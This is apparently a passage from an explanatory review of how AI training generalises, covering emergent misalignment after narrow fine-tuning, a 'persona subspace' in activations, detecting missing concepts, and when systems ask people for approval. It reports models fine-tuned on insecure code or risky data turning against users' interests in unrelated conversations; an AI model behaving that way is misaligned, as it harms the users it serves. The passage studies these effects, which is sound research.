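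These results are compatible with the failures in moving from chat to tools. The file-system tasks already involved taking actions, so the defences only had to work with new kinds of action. A model trained in conversation has to apply its training to actions for the first time. The comparison suggests that developers should include some tool use in safety training, even if they cannot cover every tool.

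### Narrow training with broad effects

In other experiments, behaviour transferred much further than intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

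*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone does not explain it. One possible explanation is that the original data fitted two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". Both rules produce the same code in training, but only the second affects conversations about other topics. The security course gives an innocent reason for the code, so the data no longer favour the second rule.

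The persona paper found evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. Harmful data from four unrelated domains shared a small set of directions in the activations, which the paper calls a persona subspace. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to 0. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a probe would be.

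The paper also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. As in the CoinRun result, varied examples help a model learn what the examples have in common, but here that was something developers would not want it to learn.

Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which test questions would later get misaligned answers. They also tried several training schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example.

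Filtering harmful actions out of training data may not prevent emergent misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes agents trained on records of tool use that another model had generated. The researchers filtered out the harmful actions in these records, but the agents were still misaligned. They suspect that other patterns in the records caused this, such as the wording or the order of the tool calls, but did not test it. Fine-tuning on harmless data also worsened scores on several general safety tests, by about as much as fine-tuning on harmful data did. Only the tests of agents' behaviour clearly distinguished the two groups of models, so a worse score on a general safety test is not enough to identify emergent misalignment.

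The size of the effect is hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It also says the reason for the broad generalisation is still contested.

Unwanted transfer is as much a reliability problem as missing transfer because both make a system's behaviour hard to predict from its training. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own records needs the chatbot to stay honest when answering questions about loans, without carrying any bad habits from the records into other subjects. The bank could miss a change in how the chatbot answers medical questions if it tests only on loans, or a failure when the chatbot uses tools if it tests only in conversation.

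### Detecting a missing concept

Developers who want to check a system's concepts often start with a list written by people, as in a concept bottleneck model, but the list may leave out something that matters. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such omissions. Its example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But the traveller can get closer to both at once by diving into the ocean, which changes the missing concept, depth.

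Frustration is a contradiction between the signs of these relationships. Depth has a negative relationship with both distances, which suggests that the distances should rise and fall together, but the traveller expects them to move in opposite directions. For known concepts 1 and 2 and a candidate feature j, the test is whether

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ)

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the candidate. The frustration score is the size of the product S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ for the candidate that contradicts the known relationship most strongly. If Z₁₂ is negative and the two similarities are −0.6 and −0.5, the score is 0.30.

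Parisini and colleagues compare candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder with known concepts from a concept bottleneck model. Their similarity score gives more weight to directions that affect an ordinary classifier's answer, especially when the classifier is unsure. In 50 pairs of simulations, the weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while an unweighted score did not reliably distinguish them (p = 0.12).

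They also tested the method on real data by hiding a concept they already knew. For sarcasm in news headlines, they kept positive and negative sentiment as concepts and hid the strength of the sentiment. For telling gulls from terns, they kept white upperparts and a gull-like shape and hid a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, the score was higher without the third concept than with it (p = 0.0488).

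This is encouraging but weak evidence. The p-values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten rounds of cross-validation that share much of their training data. The researchers also chose hidden concepts that they knew would contradict the others. A developer who didn't know which concept was missing would still have to work out what a suspicious direction in the activations meant. The method can also miss a concept that is important but unrelated to the known ones. In the simulated flat world, depth helped determine whether a treasure was nearby, but it did not contradict the two distances.

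### When to stop and ask

A system could avoid some mistakes by detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing those decisions to a person. The simplest detectors flag any difference from the training data, but many differences are harmless, such as a new brand of camera. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tests for differences that could change the answer. It trains new classifiers to stay accurate on the original data while disagreeing with the existing classifier on the new data. If they can disagree with it much more on the new data than on unseen examples from the original domain, the training data probably doesn't determine the correct answers for the new data.

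This method needs a collection of new inputs, which a developer may not have before deploying the system. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train disagreeing classifiers without such a collection. Neither method can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The reader who objected to Armstrong's account also warned against expecting any measure of uncertainty to catch every dangerous situation. Armstrong replied that he thought of detection as a matter of degree.

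Once a system has detected a problem, it may have to act before anyone can answer. Armstrong suggests acting on a cautious mixture of the possible goals. Suppose a system trained on videos of happy people might have the goal of making people happy or of making videos of happy people. One plan scores 0 on the first goal and 100 on the second, while another scores 40 on both. Averaging the scores favours the first plan, by 50 to 40. Adding their logarithms favours the second, because the logarithm of a score falls without limit as the score approaches zero. Averaging worked fairly well in CoinRun, where an agent could often get the coin on its way to the wall, but it would be a poor choice here.

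Asking a person is safer if the person can understand the question. Armstrong and colleagues could show somebody two pictures from CoinRun, but another reader of Armstrong's work pointed out that there may be no such picture for an abstract concept inside a more capable system. Too many questions also make the answers less useful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. A person would have to review 517 actions to find 18 unfamiliar ones, and might start approving them without much thought.

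*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a 2025 method that trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. To do this, the agent needs a concept of a sensitive action that works in new settings. According to the paper, most research of this kind has used structured tools, whose names and inputs make it clear what an action does. An agent that controls a computer by clicking on the screen has less information about what its actions do, since the same click can close a window or send a payment.
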